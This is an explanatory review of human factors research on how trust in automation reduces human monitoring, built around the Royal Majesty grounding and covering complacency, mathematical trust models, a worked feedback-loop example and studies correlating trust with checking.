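# Trust and monitoring of automation: how trust reduces checking, and why supervision stays imperfect

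## What supervisors of automation are asked to do, and what they miss

*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines automation as technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes. People usually still supervise it. A pilot watches the autopilot and a plant operator watches the control system, and each must notice when the machine goes wrong and step in. Supervisors often fail to do so even when the evidence is in front of them. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with equipment, have spent decades trying to explain why. Much of their work is about trust, and whether people stop checking a machine because it has worked well for them.

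### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

A standard example is the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which was sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard when it ran onto a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island on the night of 10 June 1995. The ship was about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), reconstructs the voyage almost hour by hour. The weather was clear and the sea calm, and the NTSB ruled out fatigue.

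About 52 minutes after the ship left the pier, its GPS antenna cable came apart at the connector. Investigators never learned why. The cable ran unsecured across the roof of the bridge, where somebody could have kicked it, and crew members had painted over it at least twice. Without satellite data, the GPS receiver switched, as designed, to dead reckoning, which estimates position from a known starting point and the ship's heading and speed, without correcting for wind or current. The receiver chirped for one second, about as loudly as a wristwatch alarm, and displayed SOL (satellite position not valid) and DR (dead reckoning) in small letters. It was in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch normally sat. The receiver also had a switch for a louder external alarm, but nobody had connected one.

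Two other safeguards might have caught the problem. The receiver flagged its data as invalid, but the autopilot's maker had not programmed it to read the flag. The autopilot also ran its own dead reckoning and would sound a loud alarm if the GPS position differed from it by more than 200 metres. But the GPS receiver was now doing dead reckoning too, from the same compass and speed log, so the two positions agreed and the alarm did not sound. Wind and sea pushed the ship to the west-southwest for the remaining 33 hours or so of the passage.

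Every hour during that time, the officer on watch plotted the ship's position on a paper chart, as the master required, using coordinates from the GPS. The map on the radar screen also relied on the GPS, so the plot agreed with it and could not reveal a GPS error. Loran-C, a radio navigation system that used stations on land, provided an independent position, and after the grounding it showed the ship's true location. The second officer regarded Loran-C as a backup in case the GPS failed, and did not compare the two. The navigator and the chief officer testified that they did. The chief officer remembered a difference of about a mile at 17:00 and again at 18:00, which is hard to reconcile with the ship being more than ten miles off its track by then. The NTSB concluded that deliberate cross-checking did not take place. The crew normally set the depth alarm to 3 metres of water under the keel,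 but it was still at zero, the setting used in harbour. At 3 metres it might have warned the bridge as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

On the last evening, signs that the ship was off course were also visible from the bridge. At about 18:45, the chief officer saw a radar target where and when he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. Glare from the setting sun kept him from seeing the buoy itself, but he accepted it as the right one because the displays showed the ship on course. It was probably a different buoy, about 15 miles from the right one. The second officer, who took over at 20:00, never saw the next buoy in the lanes but told the master that he had. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Lookouts reported a yellow light, then high red lights (radio towers on Nantucket), then blue and white water dead ahead. The second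 officer acknowledged the reports but took no action.

The NTSB's statement of probable cause begins with the watch officers' "overreliance on the automated features" of the bridge system, then lists poor training, poor design and procedures, and the second officer's inaction. The Board is more careful about what the officers were thinking. It says they "may have believed" that three and a half years of reliable GPS had made a second source of position unnecessary. The Board inferred this from testimony, since nobody measured the officers' trust or recorded where they looked. The same evidence supports a somewhat different explanation. Earlier GPS faults on this ship had been easy to notice because the radar map jumped about and the autopilot's alarm usually went off. A crew with that experience could easily come to expect that any GPS fault would be obvious, in which case the officers' misplaced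 trust was in the alarm at least as much as in the GPS.

### From operator to supervisor

Before automation, a watch officer gathered information about the ship's surroundings and used it to steer. On the Royal Majesty, the officer watched a system that did both, and was, in the NTSB's phrase, "out of the control loop". Bainbridge (1983) had already described the same change in process plants in *Ironies of Automation*. She argued that designers who think human operators are unreliable automate as much as they can and leave operators the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Operators are typically left to monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails. Bainbridge defines an irony as a combination of circumstances that produces the direct opposite of what one would expect. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) explains her use of the term as a solution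 that makes the problem worse.

Several of Bainbridge's ironies of automation concern monitoring. Engineers install an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is doing the job well. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the operator can't follow its decisions in real time and can judge only whether the results look acceptable. A good controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it is too late to correct. Citing laboratory studies of vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person can keep effective visual attention on something for only about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it.

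The obvious remedy is an alarm, but Bainbridge asked who would notice when the alarm stopped working. The manual for the Royal Majesty's autopilot overlooked this problem. It warned that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing a system that performed faultlessly, and suggested automating the overseeing as the next stage of development. The position alarm was a small step in that direction, and the officers seem to have left the overseeing to it. Another remedy is to make the operator keep a log, but Bainbridge thought this would do little because "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". That is a fair description of the ship's hourly fixes. Under that routine, officers read coordinates some thirty times from a screen that also displayed SOL and DR.

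Aviation went through the same change. Prinzel's NASA study, *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction* (2002), gives the example of a Northwest Airlines jet that crashed on take-off from Detroit in August 1987, killing 154 people. The crew had not extended the flaps and slats on the wings or used the checklist that would have revealed the mistake, and the system that should have warned them was not working. In both accidents the failure that mattered was rare, and the people who had to notice it were busy with other tasks, the pilots with preparing to fly and the officers with watching traffic and plotting positions.

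### The basic terms

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | The attitude that an agent will help achieve one's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability | The officers believed the GPS superior to the other position instruments and felt safe in its hands |
| Monitoring | Looking at or checking an automated system, or the raw data it works from, to find out whether it is working properly | Comparing the GPS with Loran-C every hour |
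| Verification | Checking one particular output against independent information before accepting it | Identifying a buoy by eye before reporting it as the expected one |
| Reliance | Using the automation or acting on its output | Letting the autopilot steer by GPS all the way from Bermuda |
| Reliability | The share of cases in which the automation does its task correctly | A system that corrects seven engine faults out of eight is 87.5% reliable |
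| Omission error | Failing to act because the automation gave no warning | Taking off without flaps because no warning sounded |
| Commission error | Acting on automated advice that is wrong | Reporting a buoy as passed because the map display put the ship beside it |

Definitions of "omission error" vary slightly. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, describe it as a failure to act on an accurate signal, which would also include the unread letters on the GPS screen.

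### Why trust has to be kept apart from behaviour

Trust is the hardest of these terms to define, because researchers have used the word for different things. Lee and See note that some writers define it as an expectation about what another party will do, others as a willingness to be vulnerable to that party, and others as the state of vulnerability that follows from acting on that willingness. The table uses Lee and See's own definition, which treats trust as an attitude. It draws on a scheme from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances permit. For example, an officer who believes that the GPS has been accurate for years comes to trust it, intends to steer by it, and does so unless something interferes.

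Trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance", as Lee and See put it. An operator may trust a machine but not use it because there is no time to engage it, or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Reliance also depends on workload and on the operator's confidence in doing the job by hand.

Trust and monitoring are linked just as loosely. Merritt and colleagues point out that other work can draw attention away from monitoring even when trust is low. An officer with complete faith in the GPS, meanwhile, might still compare it with Loran-C every hour because the master insists on it. That officer would be both relying heavily on the GPS and monitoring it properly, so reliance and monitoring need separate names.

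Testing whether trust reduces checking takes two separate measurements, one of trust (usually by asking people) and one of monitoring (for example, by tracking their eyes or counting how often they open the raw data). If a researcher instead concludes that an operator trusted a machine because the operator did not check it, the claim that trust reduces checking becomes true by definition, and no experiment could count against it. Trust between people gives some reason to expect a connection. Lee and See write that it "supplants supervision when direct observation becomes impractical", and part of the use of trusting a colleague is not having to watch them. But how strong the connection is with machines has to be measured.

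Trust can also be too low. Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds what the automation can do and "distrust" for trust that falls short of it. They cite paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit.

### A short history of "complacency"

Aviation used the word "complacency" for a lack of monitoring long before anyone measured monitoring in this way. In the mid-1970s NASA began to publish findings from its Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collected accounts from pilots and air traffic controllers of things that had gone wrong. According to Prinzel, the 1976 manual for coding these accounts, by Charles Billings and colleagues, defined complacency as self-satisfaction that may result in "non-vigilance based on an unjustified ...". This definition combines a feeling, a lapse in behaviour and a judgement that the assumption behind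 the lapse was unjustified. That judgement is easy for a coder to make, because the coder already knows that the system had failed.

The psychologist Earl Wiener took up the word "complacency" in 1981, in a seminar paper whose title asked whether the term was useful for air safety. He described complacency as "a psychological state characterized by a low index of suspicion". He noted that the term often appeared in incident reports and accident analyses, and proposed that researchers begin studying complacency so that they could develop countermeasures. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an aviation consultancy's article, attributes to the same paper a passage saying that experience, training and knowledge contribute to complacency, although they ought to prevent accidents. Experiments were slow to follow. Prinzel counts a 1989 study of simulated air traffic control among the first, and in 2002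 still found little consensus on what complacency was or how to measure it. SKYbrary's *Complacency*, an entry in an online safety reference, records that some in aviation safety still dispute the term.

Most researchers now start from a working definition of complacency in a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey. As Merritt and colleagues restate it, complacency occurs when a person monitoring an automated system checks it less often than some optimal or normative rate, and this leads to a performance failure. The definition no longer includes trust or a feeling of self-satisfaction, and it treats trust as a possible cause of complacency.

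In the case of the Royal Majesty, the first and third parts plainly hold, but the second needs a standard, and the written one was weak. The cruise line told officers to check the ship's position at least every 30 minutes but didn't specify how, and did not require them to compare the GPS with Loran-C. The officers fell short of good seamanship, which calls for more than one source of position, but the line did not receive a formal recommendation to make that part of its bridge practice until after the accident, in the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997). Without an agreed rate of checking, people may infer complacency from the missed failure itself, which Merritt and colleagues call somewhat circular because it defines complacency partly by its assumed result. They cite the alternative of comparing how often people look with how often they ideally should.

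### The monitoring gap

The monitoring gap describes what needs explaining without using the word complacency. It consists of the failures that a supervisor could detect with full attention but does not. The one-second chirp in the chart room may have been inaudible at the console, in which case missing it would not count towards the gap. Missing the letters SOL and DR on the screen does count, because the officers knew what they meant, had seen them before, and noticed them immediately after the ship ran aground.

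There are four main candidate explanations for the gap. The first is a feedback loop in which good performance raises trust, trust reduces checking, and reduced checking hides the failures that would have lowered trust. The second is that competing tasks take attention away from the automation. The third is that sparse monitoring is a sensible use of limited attention when failures are rare and checking takes effort, so even a supervisor who monitors sensibly will miss some failures. The fourth is that attention itself has limits, since people detect fewer rare signals the longer they watch and sometimes look straight at a display without taking in what it shows.

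## How the loop between trust and monitoring works

The feedback loop is the only one of the four explanations in which missing one failure helps cause the officer to miss the next. Suppose a watch officer begins by comparing the GPS with Loran-C every hour. The two agree week after week, and the officer comes to trust the GPS. Since the comparison takes time and never reveals a problem, the officer starts making it every few hours, and later once a watch. One night the GPS is wrong for an hour and then recovers. The officer doesn't find out, because he or she hasn't looked at the Loran-C during that hour. The GPS seems to have worked for another night, so the officer's trust stays the same or rises slightly, and the next comparison seems even less worth making.

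Engineers call this positive feedback, which means that a change in a quantity, here trust, has effects that change it further in the same direction.

Even when trust reduces checking, the loop closes only if two other conditions hold. First, some failures must be visible only to someone who checks. The broken antenna connection on the Royal Majesty was such a failure, whereas the earlier GPS faults made the radar map jump about. Second, the supervisor must treat hours without a check as hours without a fault. An officer who made ten comparisons in a hundred hours would close the loop by thinking "I have had a hundred hours without trouble" rather than "it was right ten times out of ten".

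Someone who starts out wary of a good machine should trust it more and check it less after seeing it perform well, so growing trust alone does not show that the loop is at work. The loop accounts only for the extra trust people have because failures went unnoticed.

### Two descriptions of the loop

Lee and See describe trust and reliance as a closed loop. People learn what automation can do largely by using it, so relying on it gives trust a chance to grow. They add that operators may monitor highly trusted automation less often, in which case "trust may continue to grow even if occasional faults occur". They suggest that this cycle of growing trust and less vigilant monitoring may explain why people with several tasks monitor automation imperfectly. They also offer an alternative from the psychologist Neville Moray, that such people monitor at about the optimal rate, and do not choose between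 the two.

Their diagram of the process runs from beliefs to trust, intention and reliance, then through the automation and its display back to beliefs. It has no separate step for monitoring. It would show an operator who studies the display and one who ignores it as both relying on the automation, although only the first would find out about a fault.

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 model gave attention a much larger part. The model centres on "complacency potential", a person's tendency to be less attentive towards a particular automated system. A reliable and consistent system raises this tendency, and so do some attitudes that people already hold. This tendency and the demands of other tasks bias attention, so the person looks at the raw data less, or looks without taking it in. This usually does no harm, because the person makes an omission or commission error only if the automation fails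 at that moment.

Parasuraman and Manzey draw two feedback loops from these outcomes back to complacency potential. When the automation works, the lapse in attention has no bad consequences, and complacency potential rises. They liken this positive loop to learned carelessness, in which people neglect checks more and more because earlier neglect did no harm. When the person runs into a failure, complacency potential falls. This loop is negative in the engineering sense, meaning that it counteracts the change.

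Learned carelessness differs slightly from trust in that it concerns the checks rather than the machine. An officer may know that GPS receivers sometimes go wrong and still have learned, from hundreds of skipped comparisons, that skipping one does no harm. The two also come from different experiences. A supervisor whose employer enforces a check on every case can learn that the machine is reliable but has no chance to learn that skipping checks is safe.

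### Equations for trust and reliance

Other researchers have tried to model the loop mathematically. In the early 1990s John Lee and Neville Moray had volunteers run a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant and rate their trust in it from 1 to 10 after each of 60 trials. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues, 2023) gives the resulting equation, in which trust on a given trial is a weighted sum of trust on the previous trial, the plant's performance on both trials and any faults on both trials, plus random noise. Trust has inertia because past trust carries over. A fault has its largest effect immediately, and the remaining effect fades exponentially. According to Lee and See, this kind of time-series analysis accounted for 60% to 86% of the variance in how much operators relied on the automation.

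However, the equation cannot produce the loop between trust and monitoring, because it uses the faults the experimenters recorded. It predicts that an operator who missed a fault would lose as much trust as one who saw it.

The model in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation* (Gao and Lee, 2006) comes closer because it separates what the automation can do from what the operator believes it can do. Decision field theory is a psychological theory of choice in which a person's preference for one option over another builds up gradually until it crosses a threshold. Gao and Lee apply it to an operator who repeatedly chooses between automatic and manual control.

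At each step n, an operator who can see how the automation is doing revises a belief B about its capability C:

B(n) = B(n−1) + (1/b₁) × (C(n−1) − B(n−1))

The number b₁ is 1 or more and describes how poorly the interface conveys the automation's capability. If b₁ is 1, belief jumps straight to the truth. If b₁ is 10, belief closes a tenth of the remaining distance at each step. Trust T then follows belief:

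T(n) = (1 − s) × T(n−1) + s × B(n) + ε(n)

Here s, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the new belief, and ε is random noise. A small s means a lot of inertia. The operator's self-confidence SC follows the same kind of equation, driven by beliefs about how well he or she can run the plant by hand. The operator's preference P for the automation is the difference between trust and self-confidence:

P(n) = T(n) − SC(n)

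Someone using the automation changes to manual control once P falls below −θ, and changes back only when P rises above θ.

A worked example shows the inertia. It uses s = 0.5, b₁ = 2 and θ = 0.27, values that Gao and Lee used, and omits the noise. The operator starts with a trust of 1 and keeps a steady self-confidence of 0.9. A fault then cuts the automation's capability from 1 to 0.5. Over the next four steps, belief falls to 0.75, 0.63, 0.56 and 0.53, while trust falls more slowly, to 0.88, 0.75, 0.66 and 0.59. Preference first drops below −0.27 at the fourth step, so the operator leaves the badly impaired automation in charge for three steps, although manual control would have done much better.

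Gao and Lee compared the model with data from 24 people who ran a later version of the juice plant in four-minute trials over three days. The experimenters introduced faults into the automatic controller on some trials and into manual control on others. Some participants heard sounds linked to the state of the plant, and the rest heard unrelated noise. The model accounted for 74% to 79% of the variance in reliance, depending on the condition. That is a good fit, but Gao and Lee chose the parameter values partly by searching for values that fitted the same data.

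Their sensitivity tests show more clearly which parts of the model matter. In the condition with the 79% fit, setting the threshold θ to zero reduced the fit to 6%. Without a threshold, the simulated operators switched back and forth between modes, whereas the real ones mostly stayed in one mode for a whole trial. Setting s to 1, which removes the inertia in trust and leaves only the lag in belief, reduced the fit only to 77%. So the data support a threshold for switching much more clearly than they support any particular amount of inertia in trust.

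Gao and Lee modelled the choice of control mode, and their equations have no term for monitoring. While the automation is running, the operator receives information about it at a rate fixed by the interface, and trust has no influence on how closely the operator looks. The model could easily be changed so that b₁ grows with trust and a trusting operator picks up less information, but this would only slow the operator's learning. Belief would still move towards the truth, because all the information that reaches the operator in this model is accurate. Trust can stay higher than the machine deserves only if the operator counts unexamined cases in the machine's favour.

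More recent models also predict use rather than monitoring. In *A Computational Model of Coupled Human Trust and Self-confidence Dynamics*, Williams, Yuh and Jain (2023) reject the idea that reliance depends simply on how far trust exceeds self-confidence. They cite one study in which people relied on a system they trusted less than themselves, and another suggesting that operators high in both trust and self-confidence tend to prefer more automation. Their model treats trust and self-confidence as either high or low and estimates the chance of moving from each combination to another. They fitted it to data from 340 participants in a game-based task.

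Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, modelled 16 people in a driving simulator. In their model, a driver uses the automation if trust is high enough, perceived risk is low enough or mental workload is high enough. To limit the model to twelve parameters, they assume that all three states change in the same way whether the automation is on or off. In the model, trust therefore affects reliance, but reliance does not affect later trust. The drivers wore eye-tracking glasses, which might have shown how closely they watched the road and the car's displays, but Jeevanandam and Jain did not analyse those recordings in the paper.

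### A small model of the loop

An example with invented numbers can supply the step that these equations leave out. Suppose an automated system fails in a fraction f of cases. The supervisor checks a random fraction m of all cases, and a check of a failed case finds the failure with probability d. A failure that no check finds still becomes apparent with probability v, as when a ship runs aground or a customer complains. The supervisor counts a case as a success unless a failure is discovered in one of these two ways.

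Checks bring a share m × d of the failures to light. Of the remainder, a share v come out on their own. The failure rate that the supervisor perceives is therefore:

apparent failure rate = f × (v + m × d × (1 − v))

Suppose a system fails in 5% of cases (f = 0.05), a check finds 90% of failures (d = 0.9), and a fifth of the failures that checks do not find become apparent anyway (v = 0.2). A supervisor who checks every case perceives a failure rate of 4.6%, while one who checks a tenth of the cases perceives 1.4%. The same system therefore appears to fail less than a third as often to the supervisor who checks less.

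The loop closes when checking depends on belief. Suppose the supervisor checks a share of cases equal to 20 times the apparent failure rate, up to 100%. Someone who knew the true rate of 5% would check every case. Instead, the supervisor forms a belief from each long batch of cases and uses it to set the rate of checking for the next. The table shows the share of cases checked.

| Batches completed | Starts by checking 100%, v = 0.2 | Starts by checking 10%, v = 0.2 | Starts by checking 100%, v = 0 |
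|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10% | 100% |
| 1 | 92% | 27% | 90% |
| 5 | 77% | 60% | 59% |
| 10 | 72% | 69% | 35% |
| 20 | 71% | 71% | 12% |

When some failures become apparent without checking, checking settles at about 71% and the believed failure rate at 3.6%, from either starting point. The loop reinforces itself because each reduction in checking makes the machine look more reliable, which leads to another reduction. But each reduction is only 72% as large as the one before, so the reductions soon become negligible. Adding inertia to the supervisor's belief, as in Gao and Lee's equations, would slow the approach to 71% but would not change the final level.

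A supervisor who checks every case would find 90% of the failures, while one who checks 71% of cases finds 64%, a monitoring gap of 26 percentage points. The loop causes only part of this gap. Even a supervisor who begins by checking everything misses a few failures, perceives a failure rate of 4.6%, and cuts back to checking 92% of cases. Feedback accounts for the further decline from 92% to 71%.

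If failures are never noticed without a check (v = 0), checking falls by a tenth with each batch and approaches zero. It doesn't recover, because a supervisor who has stopped checking never learns of a failure and has no reason to start again. This collapse also depends on the numbers. If the true failure rate were 6% instead of 5%, each check would find enough failures to prompt more than one further check, and checking would increase until it covered every case. The divide is this sharp because the model uses a straight-line rule to link belief to checking, and real supervisors are unlikely to behave so neatly. Still, the example shows that the same feedback can increase checking as well as reduce it.

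The distortion is proportionally larger for a better machine. Suppose the true failure rate is 1% and v is again 0.2. Under the same rule, a supervisor who knew the true rate would check 20% of cases. In the loop, checking settles at just under 5%, with a believed failure rate of 0.23%, less than a quarter of the real one. With so few checks, the supervisor learns of few failures beyond those that reveal themselves.

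The original numbers also help explain learned carelessness. A skipped check leads to a visible failure only when the machine fails (5%) and the failure reveals itself (20%), which happens 1% of the time. So of every 100 checks the supervisor skips, an average of 99 have no visible consequence, even though the machine fails in five of the 100 cases.

The loop described above arises because the supervisor counts every case with no detected failure as a success, including unchecked cases. A supervisor who counted only checked cases would find failures in f × d, or 4.5%, of them, whether checking every case or one in ten. Under the same rule, this supervisor would settle at once on checking 90% of cases. Checking fewer cases would make the estimated failure rate noisier but would not lower it, so the loop would not occur.

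Noise can also mislead this supervisor, who has about a 40% chance of finding no failures in 20 checks. Anyone who concluded from this that the machine never fails, and stopped checking, would get no further evidence. Continuing to check even a few cases would eventually correct the mistake.

Researchers could test which of the two kinds of supervisor people resemble by assigning some to check the same machine often and others seldom, then asking everyone how often it fails. If people count silence as success, those who checked less should estimate a clearly lower failure rate. If people learn only from their checks, the two groups' estimates should be about the same on average, but vary more among those who checked less.

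### How people treat missing feedback

Psychologists have studied a similar problem outside automation. An employer, for example, sees how the people it hires perform, but rarely learns how the applicants it rejected would have performed. Such selective feedback should make learning difficult, but most models of learning assume that people see a complete and representative set of outcomes.

*Constructivist Coding* (Elwin, Juslin and colleagues, 2007) tested how people learn from selective and biased feedback. They performed no worse afterwards, contrary to a common worry. They had reconstructed their stored experience partly from what they knew about the task in general, rather than simply recording the outcomes they observed.

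Henriksson, Elwin and Juslin looked more closely at cases without feedback in a later paper, *What is coded into memory in the absence of outcome feedback?* They compared several hypotheses using a model of memory in which people judge a new case by its similarity to stored ones. Feedback depended on the person's decision in some conditions and on the outcome in others. The results of three experiments supported the idea that people store a case without feedback as though it had turned out the way they thought most likely.

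Supervisors of automation face both kinds of selective feedback. Whether they learn how a case turned out depends on whether they check it and, if they don't, on the outcome, because a failure may become apparent while an ordinary success goes unnoticed. Success is the most likely outcome whenever failures are rare, so if supervisors fill in missing outcomes as people did in these experiments, they will remember nearly every unchecked case as a success, like the supervisor in the small model who counts silence as success. If a machine fails 5% of the time, "it worked" is the best guess for each unchecked case, but guessing that for a hundred cases misses about five failures.

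That is compatible with the finding that selective feedback did people no harm, provided the guesses people store are mostly right. Such guesses are good enough for many decisions, but not for monitoring, because its purpose is to catch the few cases in which the best guess is wrong.

The experiments concerned judgements and decisions about cases, so applying their results to the supervision of a machine is an inference. Supervisors may also know something about a case they did not check. An officer who skipped a comparison during a thunderstorm might think a GPS fault quite likely and remember that hour as doubtful. Someone who filled in unchecked cases in proportion, assuming that about five in every hundred had failed, would avoid the bias altogether. Even so, these studies give some psychological support to the assumption that supervisors count unchecked cases as successes.

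### When distrust prevents learning

Distrust can also sustain itself. Lee and See point out that people are unlikely to use automation they distrust, and if they do not use it they learn little about what it can do, so trust has little chance to grow. People can therefore go on distrusting a good machine, perhaps because of a few early faults, long after an engineer has fixed the problem.

Whether this happens depends on what people can see when they aren't using the machine. Gao and Lee distinguish automation whose performance is always visible from automation whose performance is visible only during use. Air traffic controllers, for example, can watch how a radar is working even when they don't accept the information it provides, but people have to use a photocopier's automatic sorter to find out whether it works. In Gao and Lee's model, when an operator gets no information about the automation,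 their belief about its capability stops moving towards the true value and drifts back towards its initial value, very slowly in most of their simulations.

Gao and Lee simulated both types of automation through a period of faults followed by a full recovery. In both cases, inertia kept the simulated operators on manual control for a while. When the automation's performance was always visible, the operators noticed the recovery and went back to using the automation. When its performance was visible only during use, they were slower to detect the recovery and less likely to return. Gao and Lee suggest that this difference may explain why experiments conflict. In Lee and Moray's juice plant, trust in an automatic pump controller never fully recovered after its reliability improved, while in other studies people resumed using repaired automation without delay.

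Small differences in initial trust can therefore have lasting effects. Lee and See describe two operators who start with slightly different levels of trust. One uses the automation, sees it work and comes to trust it more. The other stays with manual control and may come to trust the automation less. They may eventually seem to have opposite temperaments, although most of the difference comes from what each has had the chance to see.

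Distrust of this kind may be harder to correct than excessive trust. A supervisor who trusts a machine too much is still using it and may eventually notice a failure, but one who has switched it off has no chance to see it succeed. If both loops operate, supervisors learn most at intermediate levels of trust, where they trust the automation enough to use it but still check it.

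## Whether people who trust more monitor less

The loop works only if trust reduces checking. If it does, people who trust a machine more should generally look at it less than others supervising the same machine. Researchers usually test this by calculating the correlation between reported trust and behaviour, a number between −1 and 1. A correlation near zero means the two measures are more or less unrelated, and a negative correlation means that people who score high on one tend to score low on the other. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other can account for, which is 9% for a correlation of −.3.

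Researchers have studied reliance far more than monitoring, and their results are a warning against assuming that behaviour follows trust closely.

### Trust and reliance

*The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) collects 25 correlations between people's stated trust in automation and their reliance on it, measured as either switching it on or agreeing with its advice. The correlations range from −.23 to .71 and average .15, so trust accounts for only about 2% of the differences in reliance. Weighting by sample size raises the average only to about .17. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), the journal version of the review, also concludes that more trusting people do not necessarily depend more on automation. It reports that when experimenters made automation more reliable, trust ratings rose twice as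 fast as dependence.

Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, found no link between trust and use of automation. They gave 17 US Army aviators a simulator with four simultaneous tasks, such as tracking a target and handling communications, and automation that could take over any of them. The automation was 70% reliable in two of the five-minute trials and 90% reliable in the other two. The aviators answered questions about their general trust in automation before they started and about their trust in this particular automation after each trial. Those with more general trust also trusted this automation more, so the two questionnaires were consistent with each other, but neither predicted how long the aviators left the automation on. That time varied with the type of task and, when the simulator prompted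 them to switch the automation on, with how heavy their workload felt.

A study would need about 350 people, each measured once, to have a good chance of detecting a correlation of .15. With seventeen aviators, this one could easily have missed it, even over four trials. The aviators also used the automation about as much when it was 70% reliable as when it was 90% reliable, perhaps because five minutes was too short to notice the difference. Ranes and colleagues also recorded eye movements, but they analyzed only the use of the automation, so their analysis doesn't show whether the more trusting aviators watched it less.

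### The correlation between trust and monitoring

Patton averaged the correlations for monitoring separately and got −.14. Without one study, in which checking took more effort than a glance, the average was −.31, which Patton describes as a moderate relationship. These averages come from only four correlations. The table shows them with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the sample sizes, assuming each person counts as one data point.

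| Study | People | Type of checking | Correlation with trust | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muir and Moray | 6 | Monitoring a simulated process plant | −.41 | −.92 to +.60 |
| Hergeth and colleagues | 35 | Gaze, against a general disposition to trust | −.25 | −.54 to +.09 |
| Hergeth and colleagues | the same 35 | Gaze, against trust in the situation | −.27 | −.55 to +.07 |
| Pak and colleagues | 45 | Opening extra information before accepting advice | +.35 | +.06 to +.58 |

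The largest negative correlation, −.41 from six people, comes from Muir and Moray (1996), *Trust in automation. Part II*, in which operators ran a simulated plant and rated their trust in its automation. Muir and Moray reported an inverse relationship between trust and monitoring, but with so few people, the result is compatible with almost any true correlation, including a strong positive one. Their results for use of the automation also show how unstable such small samples are. They reported a high positive correlation between trust and use, but the two correlations Patton takes from their paper are −.16 and .71, each from six people.

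Hergeth, Lorenz and colleagues (2016), in *Keep your scanners peeled*, put 35 drivers in a simulator and gave them a visually demanding task while the car drove itself. They consistently found that drivers who trusted the automation more looked at it less. This is better evidence, but the sample is still small enough that the intervals for both correlations just include zero. Patton counts the two correlations separately, and so describes the evidence as coming from four studies when there are three.

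Patton left out a study by Pak and colleagues (2012) in which people could open additional information before accepting or rejecting an automated suggestion. More trusting people opened it more often. Patton's reason for excluding the study is sensible, since opening and interpreting information takes more effort than glancing at a display. It is also closer to verification than to monitoring. But Pak's study had more participants than the other two combined, and Patton's average gives it no extra weight for that. Weighting each study by its number of participants, and merging the two driving correlations into one, gives an average correlation of about +.05 with Pak's study and −.28 without it. So whether trust and checking are negatively related in this review depends on whether Pak's study is included.

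If the correlation of −.28 is right, and trust and monitoring both follow a bell curve, about 59% of the more trusting half of supervisors would be in the half that monitors less, compared with 50% if there were no relationship. That difference would be little help to an employer deciding whom to assign to monitoring.

### Trust and missed failures

Other researchers have compared trust with how well people detect failures, the purpose of monitoring. In a 2004 paper on subjective trust and monitoring behaviour, Bagheri and Jamieson found that poorer detection was not associated with higher trust. In *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, Bailey and Scerbo (2007) ran two experiments in which people flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching a display for failures. More trusting people detected failures less well, but this relationship appeared only in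 the pooled data from both experiments.

Pooling two experiments can reveal a weak relationship that neither was large enough to detect alone, but it can also create a spurious one. If people in one experiment happened to trust the system more and had a harder display to watch, trust would correlate with missed failures in the combined data, even if it made no difference within either experiment.

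In a more recent driving study, *Effects of automation trust in drivers' visual distraction during automation*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2021) measured both gaze and detection. They divided 48 drivers in Dalian, China, into two groups of 24 by their scores on a trust questionnaire. The car drove itself along a monotonous motorway for half an hour while the drivers watched videos on a tablet in the middle of the steering wheel. They were supposed to brake whenever a picture of a pedestrian appeared at the side of the screen. The more trusting group looked at the videos for longer, braked more slowly and missed more pedestrians.

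The loop would predict this result, and the drivers first filled in the questionnaire before they started, so nothing on the road could have affected those initial answers. The evidence on looking at the road is weaker. In the first ten minutes, the more trusting group spent about 27% less time looking ahead, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = .06). Over the whole half hour, the difference was further from significant. By the last ten minutes, the two groups responded to the pedestrians about equally accurately. It is also possible that some people are more relaxed than others, and so both give more trusting answers and watch more television.

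### Rail signallers

Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, studied railway signallers who had worked with their automation for at least five years. Volunteers in simulator studies have usually used theirs for an hour or two. The signallers worked at four British control centres and supervised Automatic Route Setting (ARS), which sets routes for trains from the timetable and decides which train goes first when some are late. Signallers can let ARS work or set a route themselves before it does.

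A researcher sat beside each signaller for an hour and a half in the late afternoon and recorded the signaller's activity every five seconds. On average, the signallers spent 48% of the time monitoring, 9% intervening and 22% on "quiet time", which included chatting, reading the paper and making tea. The share spent monitoring ranged from 16% to 73%. Traffic at a given workstation was almost the same from day to day, so Balfe and colleagues attribute most of the variation to the individual signallers.

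They then compared signallers who monitored a lot with signallers who monitored little, relative to others at the same workstation, on 19 statements about ARS. The groups did not differ on any of them, including "I trust ARS". But signallers who rarely intervened expressed more trust than those who intervened often, and were more likely to say that they understood how the system worked and why it made its decisions.

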